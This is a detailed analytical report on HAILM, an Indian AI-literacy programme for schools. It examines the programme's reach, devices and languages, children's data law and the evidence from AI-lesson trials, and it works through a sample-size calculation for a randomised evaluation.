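Challenges of this kind are hard to mark when many pupils enter. If 75,000 pupils each submitted a project and a judge spent ten minutes on each, the marking would take 12,500 hours, or more than six people working full-time for a year. The first round will probably have to be a test that software can mark or a selection by each school. Selection by schools would spread the places more evenly than a national ranking, which would favour pupils with good computers and coaching.

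The final would also be expensive. If travel, food and lodging came to ₹5,000 a person, the total for 3,300 people would be ₹1.65 crore. The organisers have not said who would pay, whether there is an entry fee, or whether pupils on the free course can enter.

Web searches found no date for HAILM's Olympiad or its final. They do find other AI olympiads, which schools could easily confuse with it:

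- The Indian National AI Olympiad is for Classes 9 to 12. The Indian arm of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, runs it. Free Press Journal's *'Indian National AI Olympiad 2026' Registrations Open To Nurture School-Level AI Talent* (2025) gives 18 January 2026 as the date of the online test, and says that top performers could qualify for the International Olympiad in AI in Abu Dhabi.
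- The GLF AI Olympiad is for Classes 3 to 10. The Global Learning Foundation launched it at IIT Bombay on 28 August 2026, six weeks after HAILM's launch, as reported in Odisha Diary's *Global Learning Foundation in association with STEMLearn.AI and Techfest, IIT Bombay, Launches* (2026).

HAILM's competition will therefore have rivals for the same pupils' time, and one of those rivals already leads to an international contest. If the organisers want to hold HAILM's competition this school year, they have little time left before the board examinations.

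### Progress since July

Web searches found only one new partnership, a 13 November agreement with the Millennium Group of Schools. Odisha Diary reports that more than 8,000 students and 500 educators in eight cities are "to undertake" HAILM's courses under the agreement. It is not known how many have started, what the courses cost, if anything, or whether the group's schools were already among the 750. If all 8,000 students took an advanced course at the private school price, HAILM would earn ₹24 lakh to ₹40 lakh.

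The agreement covers one educator for every 16 students, which fits Yadav's view that teachers matter most. HAILM would need 2,500 agreements of this size to reach its target of two crore students, or more than two a day for three years.

The Millennium schools may also have been unusually easy to persuade. Education21's *The Millennium School inaugurates AI Labs across its three schools in Punjab* (2025) reported that three schools of that name opened AI labs in March 2025, more than a year before HAILM existed. If they belong to the same group, as the name suggests, the group was already spending money on AI. Schools with no computer teacher will be harder to sign up.

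According to ThePrint, the organisers promised details of the state-by-state rollout "in the coming months". More than four months later, a handful of searches found no list of states and no decision from Haryana or Delhi on HAILM's proposals, though talks may be continuing in private.

Both governments have other options. Haryana's education department planned its own AI course for government schools, according to The Tribune's *Haryana's government schools to begin AI courses from March 2026*. A later report, The Tribune's *Haryana to introduce AI, FinTech in government schools*, describes plans to offer AI as part of vocational education, which the state wants to extend from 31 to 60 per cent of secondary pupils in 2026–27. The telecoms company Reliance Jio also offers a free four-module course there. Babushahi's *Reliance Jio initiates campaign to make school students and teachers AI-Ready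 across* (2026) says 455 Haryana schools had registered by the end of January, well over half of HAILM's national total at launch.

Delhi has had a partner for AI literacy, the non-profit Central Square Foundation, since 2025. *AI Education Hits Classrooms* (Sharma, 2025) reported that Delhi's government would launch the AI Samarth curriculum with the foundation that May, for Classes 6 to 10. Delhi's AI Grind programme, which the chief minister launched in December 2025, is a competition rather like HAILM's Olympiad. Pupils build prototypes to tackle problems such as pollution. The education site Careers360 reports that officials expected the programme to reach about 5 lakh learners and produce 100 finalists. HAILM would have to offer Delhi something these programmes lack, perhaps lessons for Classes 3 to 5 or more help for principals.

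### Reach in other Indian programmes

Programmes count their reach in different ways, so their headline numbers are hard to compare. Suppose a school with 1,000 pupils signs up for a course. It might create accounts for 600 pupils, 250 of whom finish the course and 150 of whom take a test at the end. An organiser could report 1,000 pupils reached or 150 pupils tested, and both would be accurate. The table separates these stages for HAILM and four other programmes.

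| Programme | Schools | Pupils expected, enrolled or reached | Pupils who finished | Pupils tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAILM | 750 signed up by July 2026 | Over 8,000 in the Millennium agreement; target of 2 crore in three years | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Samarth | Over 15,000 by May 2026 | 25 lakh reached, including teachers and parents; target of 50 lakh | Unknown | Unknown |
| YUVA AI for All | Open to all citizens, not only schools | Target of 1 crore people | Unknown | Unknown |
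| NeeevAI | Nearly 26,000 by November 2026 | 31 lakh expected by April 2027 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Uttar Pradesh's AI for All | 1,200 planned | Over 2 lakh planned | Unknown | 50,000 by August 2026 |

AI Samarth is the most useful comparison for HAILM's target because it is also an AI literacy programme that works through schools. It has funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and works with state governments. Central Square Foundation reports that AI Samarth had reached 25 lakh people in at least 296 districts by May 2026, an average of about 167 per school. HAILM's target is eight times as many people, counting only pupils, and it has no announced funder the size of Google.org. The foundation's page doesn't define "reach", so a person who watched one video may count the same as one who took every lesson.

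Everyone who completes YUVA AI for All, the short national course, gets a government certificate, according to Careers360. The government must therefore be able to count the people who finish, but searches found no total. Jaspreet Bindra, who helped create the course, also worked on Yuva.ai, a related government platform. Bindra told Kanchwala (2026), in *'The Intention Was To Build A National Learning Ecosystem'*, that the platform spreads through schools and community organisations because learners can't be relied on to find it themselves. HAILM uses the same approach, which makes sense for children because they will mostly take the course their school chooses.

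HAILM's target of two crore students is about 150 times the number of students and teachers the government aimed to train under one set of skills programmes, which included SOAR, the AI course for Classes 6 to 12. New India Samachar gave that number as 1.34 lakh in March 2026.

NeeevAI has the most schools in the table, but its pupil figure is a forecast. An undated company profile on the website of Terrapinn, which organises trade events, lists over 50,000 students reached. The company may have grown a great deal since then, but it would need about 60 times that number to meet its forecast. Its full course is demanding, at 50 hours a year for each Class, so many of the 26,000 schools may use only part of it.

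Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, has published the most informative result. In March 2026 its government made a four-hour AI course compulsory in vocational training for Classes 9 to 12, according to Hindusthan Samachar's *UP Govt integrating AI with 'Project Praveen', 2 lakh students to get*. KNN India's *UP Introduces AI Training For Class IX–XII Students Under Project Praveen* (2026) reported that the plan would cover over 2 lakh pupils in 1,200 government schools. By 9 August, 50,000 had taken the test, scoring 70.41 on average, according to Hindustan Times' *Uttar Pradesh govt's ‘AI for All’ course sees 50,000 students achieve 70.41* (2026).

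About a quarter of the planned pupils had taken the test in less than five months. Their course was short, compulsory and backed by the state. HAILM's courses are voluntary for schools and, at least for the Millennium pupils, self-paced, so HAILM could easily reach a smaller share of its planned pupils unless teachers set aside lesson time. The average score of 70 is harder to interpret, because the test may have been easy and there is no score from before the course to compare it with.

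HAILM could publish better figures than most of these programmes with little extra work. Its learning management system should already record which pupils open a lesson and which finish the course, and the organisers could release both totals alongside the number of schools.

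## The learning platform: devices, languages and children's data

HAILM's lessons reach pupils through a learning management system for mobile phones, which will initially be in English and Hindi, according to The Week. PTI's report in ThePrint also lists video lessons, interactive activities, live sessions and classroom teaching material. Neither report explains whether the system is an app or a website, or whether it works offline.

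It is also unclear whose phones the pupils use. They might each use one at home, share a few in class, or watch a lesson that the teacher projects from a single phone. The agreement with the Millennium schools suggests individual use, because Odisha Diary describes the courses there as self-paced, and pupils can't set their own pace when the whole class is watching the same video.

### From sign-up to a finished lesson

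Suppose Asha is in Class 7 at a private school that joined HAILM in July. She might complete one lesson as follows.

| Step | Reported or presumed |
|---|---|
| The school signs up | Reported |
| Her principal gets help with an AI policy and her teachers get training | Reported, but they may come later than the first lessons |
| The school or HAILM creates an account with her name and Class | Presumed |
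| Asha opens the platform on a phone and picks English or Hindi | The phone and the languages are reported; the choice is presumed |
| She starts the free foundation course for Classes 6 to 8 | The free course and the pathway are reported; how they fit together is presumed |
| She watches a video and does an interactive activity | The formats are reported; their order is presumed |
| She joins a live session or a classroom activity | The formats are reported; who leads them is unknown |
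| The platform marks the lesson as complete | Presumed |

HAILM could count a lesson as complete when the video ends, when Asha passes a quiz, or when a teacher approves her work. The video ending would be weak evidence that she watched it, since she could leave it playing while she has dinner.

Humain Learning's paid courses may suggest how HAILM lessons work, though the link between the two is an inference. The courses run on Edmingle, a commercial platform, and each module has slides, preparatory reading and home tasks. In the first course, the only home task in the last two modules was a feedback form. The version for Grades 8 to 12 has an assignment in all six modules.

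Assignments are hard to offer free to large numbers of pupils. A teacher who spent five minutes on each pupil's work would need about 83 hours to mark one assignment from 1,000 pupils. HAILM's free course therefore probably relies on quizzes that software can mark, perhaps with some written work that AI marks.

### Computers, internet and electricity in schools

Most of HAILM's first schools are affiliated with the CBSE, ICSE and IB boards, and are probably better equipped than average. To reach its target of two crore pupils, HAILM would have to work in many schools with much less equipment.

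The Press Information Bureau's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) summarises the education ministry's school database and gives the latest national figures, for 2025–26. *Years after NEP spoke of digital literacy, 3 of 4 govt schools* (2026), from the news site Newslaundry, uses the same database to compare desktop computers in government schools and in private schools that get no government aid. CrackitToday's *UDISE+ 2024-25 report* has the comparison for internet access, but it is a year older and comes from an exam-coaching site, so it is less reliable. The Ministry of Education's *Government School Enrollment under UDISE+* (2026) gives the electricity figure for government schools.

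| Facility | All schools, 2025–26 | Government schools | Private schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 69.9% | 25.5% with a working desktop (2025–26) | 63.2% with a working desktop (2025–26) |
| Internet | 67.4% | 58.6% (2024–25) | 77.1% (2024–25) |
| Electricity | 95% | 94.5% (2024–25) | No separate figure found |

The computer figures measure different things. Even if every school outside Newslaundry's two groups had a working desktop, only about 40 per cent of schools nationally would have one. The official 69.9 per cent must therefore include schools with other devices, such as laptops and tablets, or with computers that don't work. Neither figure shows how many pupils share each machine.

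All these figures are also shares of schools, not pupils. Small village schools are probably the least likely to have a computer, so the share of pupils without one at school should be lower than the share of schools without one.

Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, reports that a NITI Aayog study found about 1.19 lakh schools, or about 8 per cent of all schools, without a functional electricity connection in 2024–25.

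The share of government schools with working desktops varies widely between states. Newslaundry found that it was 6.4 per cent in Uttar Pradesh, 7.6 per cent in Madhya Pradesh and 9.5 per cent in Bihar, but 85.8 per cent in Tamil Nadu and 95.2 per cent in Punjab. In Delhi, one of the two governments to which HAILM has sent a proposal, it was 99.9 per cent. Uttar Pradesh has run its own AI course, but planned it for fewer than 1 per cent of its government schools.

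### What phones solve and what they leave to families

Phones could help most where a school has internet but few computers, because the school could use a phone-based course without waiting for a lab. In Bihar, 19 per cent of government schools that teach Class 6 or above had a computer lab in 2024–25 and 86 per cent had internet, according to the Ministry of Education's *Functional Computer Labs and Internet in Government Schools* (2026). In Andhra Pradesh, the figures were 30 and 99 per cent.

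Bihar's internet figure may overstate access, however. BEPC, the state's school project agency, recorded a rise in the share of government schools with internet from 12 to 85 per cent in a single year. The state may have connected tens of thousands of schools, or schools may have started counting connections they had previously left out. The figure also doesn't show whether a connection is fast enough for a live session.

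At home, a phone-based course depends on the family's phone. The Annual Status of Education Report for 2024, a large survey of rural households led by the non-profit Pratham, found that nearly 90 per cent of 14- to 16-year-olds had a smartphone at home and about 82 per cent could use one. Among those who could use one, about 36 per cent of boys and 27 per cent of girls had their own.

The survey also asked teenagers to do simple tasks on a phone, such as setting an alarm. Boys did better than girls in most of the country, but in several southern states, including Kerala, girls did as well or better. A phone-based course could therefore disadvantage girls more in some states than in others. Nearly all of HAILM's youngest pupils will have to borrow a phone.

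Borrowing a phone is probably a bigger obstacle than paying for data. A ten-minute video in standard definition uses roughly 100 megabytes, a small part of the daily allowance on a typical Indian prepaid plan. But if a father has the family's only smartphone at work until 8 p.m., and two children then need it for homework, a third may not get a turn. That child would also miss any live afternoon session. Parents must also supervise a young child who is using the phone for a lesson, because the child can easily switch to YouTube.

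Using phones at school would avoid some of these problems, but many Indian schools don't let pupils bring them. Phones also don't suit HAILM's Scratch lessons, because the Scratch editor is designed for computers and tablets. A pupil with only a phone could watch a lesson but would struggle to build anything. Blockly works better on small screens.

### Lessons with few or no devices

Two days before HAILM's launch, Bakhsh (2026) argued in Outlook India magazine's *AI in Education* that missing digital infrastructure and undertrained teachers were hindering the country's ambitions for AI in schools. Bakhsh also criticised AI tools that do not account for children's cultural background. The NITI Aayog study supports the point about infrastructure. According to NDTV, it found that more than a third of schools had no computers and nearly seven in ten had no smart classroom.

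One reply is that pupils can learn the basics without devices, for example by solving CBSE's puzzles or sorting limes from mangoes on a blackboard.

This works well for teaching the principles of machine learning, but less well for teaching pupils to judge AI output, because they need real output to judge. One phone per class would often be enough to provide it. A teacher could collect a chatbot's answers the evening before and copy them onto the blackboard for pupils to check. The lesson would work during a power cut, and no pupil would need to open an account.

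Pupils who want to train a classifier or build an agent need to use a device regularly. The criticism therefore applies much more to HAILM's pathway for Classes 9 to 12 than to the one for Classes 3 to 5.

### Languages

English and Hindi should be enough for most of HAILM's first schools, since private schools under the national boards teach mainly in English. But they leave out many pupils in state-board schools who study in Tamil, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu or another regional language. India's constitution lists 22 languages. In the 2011 census, about 44 per cent of people gave Hindi as their mother tongue, a figure that includes speakers of Bhojpuri and many other related languages.

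The three large states with the fewest desktops in Newslaundry's figures, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, all teach mainly in Hindi. A phone-based course in Hindi would suit them well. Tamil Nadu and Punjab have plenty of computers, but many of their government school pupils study in Tamil or Punjabi, and Tamil Nadu's government schools don't teach Hindi.

Some comparable programmes offer many more languages. For example, YUVA AI for All offers 11 and Bodhan AI's pilot for teachers offers 12. Central Square Foundation's *Empowering Bharat with AI Literacy* explains that users can search AI Samarth's free videos, slides and lesson plans by language.

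Teaching in Hindi alone is still useful. NITI Aayog's *This IIT Madras Initiative Is Breaking Language Barriers in AI Education* describes six free beginners' courses in Hindi, including one for teachers. Each takes 25 to 45 hours, according to IIT Madras.

AI has made translation cheap, so HAILM could probably add languages quickly, but some lessons need more than translation. For example, a lesson that pauses for a guess after "The monsoon usually reaches Kerala in" would have to pause somewhere else in Hindi, because the word for "in" comes after the month and the verb comes last. Teachers who speak each language would also need to check the technical terms and replace examples that pupils don't recognise.

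### The law on children's data

India's main privacy law is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, and the government issued rules under it in November 2025. The Act defines a child as anyone under 18, which covers nearly every HAILM pupil.

The Act's main duties fall on the "data fiduciary", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Before using a child's data, the fiduciary must get a parent's consent and check that the person giving it is an identifiable adult. It can check this using details it already holds, details the parent provides, or a digital token from an authorised service such as DigiLocker, the government's online document store. The Act also bans tracking children, monitoring their behaviour, targeting advertising at them, and using their data in ways likely to harm their well-being.

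Teachers need to see who has finished a lesson on a learning platform, which a strict ban on tracking would prevent. The rules therefore exempt educational institutions from the consent requirement and the tracking ban when they track pupils for their own educational activities or for pupils' safety. The exemption should apply if Asha's school sees that she failed a quiz on bias and gives her another exercise. It would not cover a company that used the same result to choose which paid course to advertise to her.

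The exemption clearly covers schools, but it is less clear whether a company that supplies lessons to them counts as an educational institution. The company's legal position is stronger if it acts as a "data processor", which handles data only on the school's instructions.

Indian platforms divide this responsibility differently. EaseToLearn's *Privacy Policy* (2026) names the company as the fiduciary, so parents with a complaint would start there. School Harmony Hub's *Privacy Policy* (2026) makes the school the fiduciary and the platform the processor, so parents would go to the school first.

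The Act takes effect in stages.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | The definitions, and the Data Protection Board of India, which rules on breaches |
| 13 November 2026 | Provisions on consent managers, services through which people can give and withdraw consent |
| 13 May 2027 | Most other duties, including parental consent and the limits on tracking children |

HAILM therefore launched ten months before the protections for children take effect. From May 2027, breaching the duties towards children can bring a penalty of up to ₹200 crore. Until then, the older Information Technology Act protects a short list of sensitive data, which includes passwords, health records and biometrics but not a pupil's name or quiz scores.

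### HAILM's privacy policy

Web searches found no privacy policy for HAILM. One may exist inside the platform or in the contracts with schools, but parents can't easily read it before their child joins. Neither The Week nor PTI mentions pupils' data.

The *Privacy Policy* (2026) of LearnBharat, another Indian school platform, covers the collection of pupils' names, grades, answers, scores and progress, along with their type of device and patterns of use. It also covers audio recordings for speech tests, which the platform processes on the device where possible. HAILM would need the names, Classes and progress records to run its courses, but it may not need the rest.

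The AI character for younger pupils raises a more serious problem if it is a live chatbot, because anything children confide in it could also go to the company whose language model it uses. Before signing up, a school should find out whether the character is a live chatbot, who can read the conversations, and how soon HAILM deletes them.

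## Evidence on whether AI literacy lessons work

Web and news searches found no pilot, test result or outside evaluation of HAILM's lessons. The Week and ThePrint reported the launch without mentioning any results or a plan to collect them. Odisha Diary's figures for the Millennium schools are for people who are going to take the courses. The programme launched in July, so it could hardly have a full year's results yet. The organisers could have tried the lessons in a few schools beforehand, but if they did, they haven't published the outcome.

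Studies of similar lessons elsewhere are therefore the best guide. They show fairly convincingly that children can learn about AI within weeks. But many are small, and it is much less clear whether ordinary teachers could get the same results or how much pupils remember a year later.

### Self-ratings and tests

The easiest way to measure AI literacy is to ask students to rate themselves. In *AISCliteracy* (2025), students rated statements such as "I can give examples of how AI is used in everyday life". They could agree with this statement without giving an example. Their ratings averaged 0.79 on an index with a maximum of 1.

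In *When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed*, Erbaş and Topçubaşı (2026) tested third-grade pupils in Türkiye with eight open-ended tasks, each worth up to three marks. One task was about a corridor light with a motion sensor. A pupil who called the light AI because it comes on by itself would get at most one mark. For full marks, the pupil would have to explain that somebody set the rule in advance and that the light doesn't learn from examples.

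A confident pupil who thinks every robot is AI will give a high self-rating but do badly on the corridor light question. Lessons can even lower a pupil's self-rating while improving her test answers. For example, a girl who rates her understanding of AI at 4 out of 5 before a course may rate it at 3 afterwards because she has realised how much she had missed, although she now answers the corridor light question correctly. Another pupil may give a higher rating just because the course was fun. Self-ratings were also a poor guide to knowledge among the Taiwanese teachers whom Zhang and colleagues tested.

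Self-reports can show that pupils felt better informed, but not whether they knew more. This weakens studies such as *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026), which used self-reports to estimate how one-off workshops changed pupils' knowledge and confidence.

Two tests of knowledge can also give different results. Adult trainees in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) improved clearly on end-of-unit quizzes, but their scores on general AI literacy tests did not rise significantly. The first of the two cohorts had only 13 trainees, so the general tests could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, if HAILM's platform includes quizzes on its own lessons, rising scores on them would be weak evidence of wider AI literacy.

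Researchers can also watch pupils use a chatbot, which is closer to everyday life. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025), 111 pupils in six secondary classrooms in East Asia wrote prompts, and an AI system graded the prompts against set criteria.

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, is due to assess media and AI literacy in 2029. The assessment, which is the subject of AI Literacy Framework's *Shaping Future Success*, will compare countries, so it can't show whether a particular programme works.

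### Trials of AI lessons

The Turkish study is the most relevant to HAILM's youngest pupils because its participants were in third grade, which corresponds to Class 3. Two classes (46 pupils) had 14 to 18 hours of lessons over eight weeks, in which they built LEGO models. Some models followed fixed rules, and others used a classifier that the pupils had trained. Two other classes (47 pupils) had their usual Life Studies lessons on similar themes, such as road safety and recycling, with no teaching about AI.

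| Test | Group | Average before | Average after | After, adjusted for starting scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (out of 24) | AI lessons | 8.9 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| AI literacy (out of 24) | Usual lessons | 7.4 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Computational thinking (out of 23) | AI lessons | 10.6 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| Computational thinking (out of 23) | Usual lessons | 11.8 | 12.0 | 11.5 |

The pupils' explanations also improved. In one activity, they trained the classifier to recognise body poses and made each pose stand for a type of waste. At first they said the model recognised plastic or paper. Later, one child explained, "It does not really see the plastic. It sees the movement I make."

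After adjustment, pupils who took the AI lessons scored about 1.25 standard deviations higher on AI literacy than pupils who had no AI lessons, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 89th. HAILM should expect a much smaller gain, partly because one of the researchers, who had taught robotics and AI for more than ten years, taught all the lessons. The researchers also wrote the test to match the lessons, and the comparison group had none, so almost any competent teaching would have produced a gap. The researchers did not test pupils again later to see whether the gains lasted.

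*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a brief workshop improved how French pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, managed their use of a chatbot on science problems. The researchers judged the pupils by their behaviour with the chatbot, which is a strength. But the timetable determined which classes got the workshop. Of the 162 pupils who started, 27 attended the workshop but were absent for the test, and another 19 did not finish the exercises. If the absent pupils were less diligent than the rest, the workshop will look more effective than it was.

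The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* describes a randomised evaluation of an after-school AI programme that ran for six weeks in Edo, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Pupils then took a pen-and-paper test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. Those who got a place in the programme did significantly better, according to the results that Human Progress reprinted. This is the strongest design of the four trials because random assignment makes the groups much more comparable at the start. However, the programme used AI mainly to teach English, so it is only indirect evidence about lessons on AI itself.

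Lessons without computers also look promising. In *A Structured Unplugged Approach for Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education* (2025), 57 per cent of the children gave valid reasons for their answers after the lessons, up from 9.5 per cent in a questionnaire beforehand. However, the percentages fit a class of about 23, so the rise is from two children to 13. The exercises at the end also differed from the first questionnaire, which may explain part of the change.

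### The large average in reviews

*The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) combines 57 results from 16 articles about school AI lessons and finds an average gain of 0.89 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.55 to 1.24. A gain of 0.89 would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 81st. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms*, an earlier review of 64 Korean studies from 2019 to 2023, found almost the same average gain, 0.90.

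These effects are unusually large for education. In large randomised trials of school programmes, 0.2 would be a good result. The effects may be larger for AI lessons because many pupils start with little knowledge about AI, and beginners improve quickly. But tests that closely match the lessons also raise the average effect.

Publication bias is another likely cause. If ten teams try similar lessons and only the five with good results publish, a review of the published papers will overstate the average gain. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* found severe publication bias among 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. Those results concern AI tools that help pupils learn other subjects, so the size of the bias may be different for lessons about AI. However, small studies by enthusiastic researchers are common in both fields.

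The 2026 review found no significant difference between school levels and interprets this as a sign that AI lessons work consistently. But it covered 16 articles, so it could have missed quite large differences, and it is weak evidence that Class 3 pupils gain as much as Class 9 pupils. *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025) reports that research on schoolchildren has also grown more slowly than research on older students.

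### The test of 142 Class 8 pupils

There is even less evidence on Indian pupils. Kanvaria and Tigga (2026), in *Exploring the Foundations of AI Literacy among Middle-Stage Students*, tested 142 Class 8 pupils at CBSE schools that taught an AI module within computer science. Kanvaria and Tigga submitted the paper in September 2025, before the 2026 curriculum began, so the pupils had studied an older module.

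The average score was 23.4 out of 30. The standard deviation was 3.9, and individual scores ranged from 11 to 28.

| Type of question | Average mark | Share of marks |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 7.9 out of 9 | 88% |
| Understanding | 7.4 out of 9 | 82% |
| Applying knowledge | 4.2 out of 6 | 70% |
| Analysing | 3.8 out of 6 | 63% |

(The paper gives slightly higher percentages for the last two rows, 74.9 and 64.8, which don't match its own average marks.)

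Pupils did worst on the analysing questions, where they had to tell AI from other technology and judge statements about smart devices. This suggests that they knew the definitions better than they could apply them. But the analysing questions may have been harder, as such questions usually are.

The study can't show how much of this the pupils learned at school, because they took no test before the lessons and weren't compared with pupils who hadn't taken the module. Some may have learned the answers from phones or family. Kanvaria and Tigga wrote the test themselves and report no figure for its reliability, meaning how consistently it measures the same thing. They also chose the schools deliberately, so the results may not be typical of CBSE schools. The number of schools is unclear, because the abstract gives three and the methods section gives two.

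In a self-rating questionnaire, only 17 per cent of the pupils strongly agreed that they could identify AI tools, although they had done well on factual recall. "Strongly agree" is a high threshold, but the gap is another reason to use both kinds of measure. Pupils reported using AI more in social media and voice assistants than in chatbots, so lessons for this age should probably cover recommendation feeds as well as LLMs.

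### Starting in Class 3 or later

The case for starting early is that children already meet AI and form wrong ideas about it. Before the Turkish lessons, about half of the 93 pupils judged AI mainly by visible features, such as whether something moved or was a robot. Eight weeks later, 45 per cent of those in the usual lessons still did, compared with 11 per cent of those in the AI lessons. At HAILM's launch, Sood similarly linked early understanding to better judgement. *Latent profiles of AI literacy among K-12 students* adds that an early start can motivate disadvantaged pupils to study or work in AI.

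This evidence shows that 8-year-olds can learn about AI. It doesn't show that they will know more at 14 than classmates who started at 11, since older children may learn the same material faster. None of the trials followed pupils for long enough to find out, although *Learning AI Early* (2026) notes a growing push for AI education in elementary schools.

One argument for waiting is that many young children can't yet read well enough to benefit. In the Annual Status of Education Report for 2024, a survey of rural households, only about a quarter of Class 3 children in government schools could read a Class 2 text. About a third of all rural Class 3 children could do a simple subtraction. Children need to be able to read a chatbot's answer before they can check it. NEP 2020 makes basic literacy and numeracy in primary school the "highest priority", and adds that the rest of the policy will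 become relevant to pupils only once they have these skills. A programme that claims to align with NEP 2020 should take this into account.

Some governments have chosen a later start. CBSE begins AI lessons in Class 6, after three years of computational thinking. In October, *CM* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Karnataka was considering extending AI training in government schools to Class 6. These decisions may reflect budgets and staffing as much as research on how children learn.

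The Turkish data give little support to CBSE's argument that reasoning puzzles prepare children for AI. Among the 46 pupils who took the AI lessons, gains in computational thinking were only weakly correlated with gains in AI literacy (0.20, which could be chance in a group that small). The researchers concluded that the two are related but distinct. The study didn't directly test CBSE's plan, because the pupils learned both at once rather than one after the other.

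A course like the Turkish one would take only about 2 per cent of the 800 teaching hours that Indian law requires each year in Classes 1 to 5. But Erbaş and Topçubaşı didn't test what the pupils missed in Life Studies.

Whether the course is worth teaching therefore depends on how well a school's pupils read. In schools where nearly all Class 3 pupils read fluently, including many of the private schools HAILM has signed up, a short course has little downside and may correct some misconceptions. Schools where most Class 3 pupils can't read fluently would do better to spend those hours on reading.

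### How HAILM could test its lessons

HAILM can't train every new school at once, so some will have to wait. If the organisers chose at random which schools start first, the waiting schools would be a fair comparison group and would still get the programme later. Schools that volunteer to go first probably have keener principals, and their pupils might do better even without HAILM.

The trial would need enough pupils to distinguish a real gain from chance. If the organisers wanted to detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, that would be about 0.8 of a mark out of 30 on a test like Kanvaria and Tigga's, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. A small target is sensible because CBSE schools waiting for HAILM would still teach the board's own AI lessons in Classes 6 to 8, so the trial would measure only what HAILM adds.

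With n pupils in each group, luck alone typically makes the two averages differ by about √(2/n) standard deviations, an amount called the standard error. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because luck alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only 5 per cent of the time.

The trial should also have 80 per cent power, which means that it would detect a real gain of 0.2 four times in five. If the real gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, bad luck would push the result below the threshold about half the time. The organisers need a margin of another 0.84 standard errors, because a result falls that far below the true value only about one time in five. The real gain must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

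0.2 = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 2 × 196 = 392 pupils per group.

This would be enough if the pupils' scores were independent, for example if each pupil came from a different school. But pupils at one school share teachers, equipment and often similar family incomes, so their scores tend to be alike. A within-school correlation of 0.15 means that 15 per cent of the variation in scores is between schools and the rest is within them. The thirtieth pupil at a school therefore adds much less information than the first.

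To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number of pupils by the design effect, which is 1 plus the correlation times one less than the number of pupils per school. With 30 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.15 = 5.35. Multiplying 392 by 5.35 gives about 2,100 pupils, or 70 schools, in each group. The whole trial would need 4,200 pupils in 140 schools, less than a fifth of the 750 schools that had signed up by the launch.

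Testing more pupils at each school would save very few schools.

| Pupils tested per school | Design effect | Schools per group | Pupils per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.35 | 93 | 930 |
| 30 | 5.35 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 60 | 9.85 | 65 | 3,900 |

By the same arithmetic, the four classes in Türkiye are a very small sample. If classmates' scores had a correlation of 0.15, the 46 pupils in the two AI classes would provide about as much information as 11 pupils whose scores were independent.

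The correlation of 0.15 is an assumption, and the true figure could be higher because Indian schools differ so much. At 0.25, the trial would need 108 schools per group. A test at the start would reduce the number of schools needed. If starting scores explained half of the variation in final scores, both between schools and within them, about 35 schools per group would be enough at a correlation of 0.15.

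The organisers would need schools that haven't started yet and will accept either start date. They could sort these schools by board, language and type, then draw half of each set at random, so that one group didn't get most of the expensive private schools. They should pick the 30 pupils at random from one Class before the draw. Otherwise a principal who knows the result might put forward the best pupils.

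Someone outside HAILM should write the final test, and the markers shouldn't know which schools had started the lessons. For some questions, pupils could look for errors in a printed chatbot answer, which would test their judgement without any devices. The analysis should keep every school in its original group, even schools that drop the lessons halfway, because dropping out is part of how the programme works in practice.

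The trial can compare taught and untaught pupils only until the waiting schools start their lessons. If the first group started in April 2027 and the second in April 2028, pupils could take the main test in November 2027 and a second one in early March 2028, about three months after the first group's lessons ended. To find out whether gains last for a year, HAILM would have to ask the second group to wait longer, perhaps offering free advanced courses in return.
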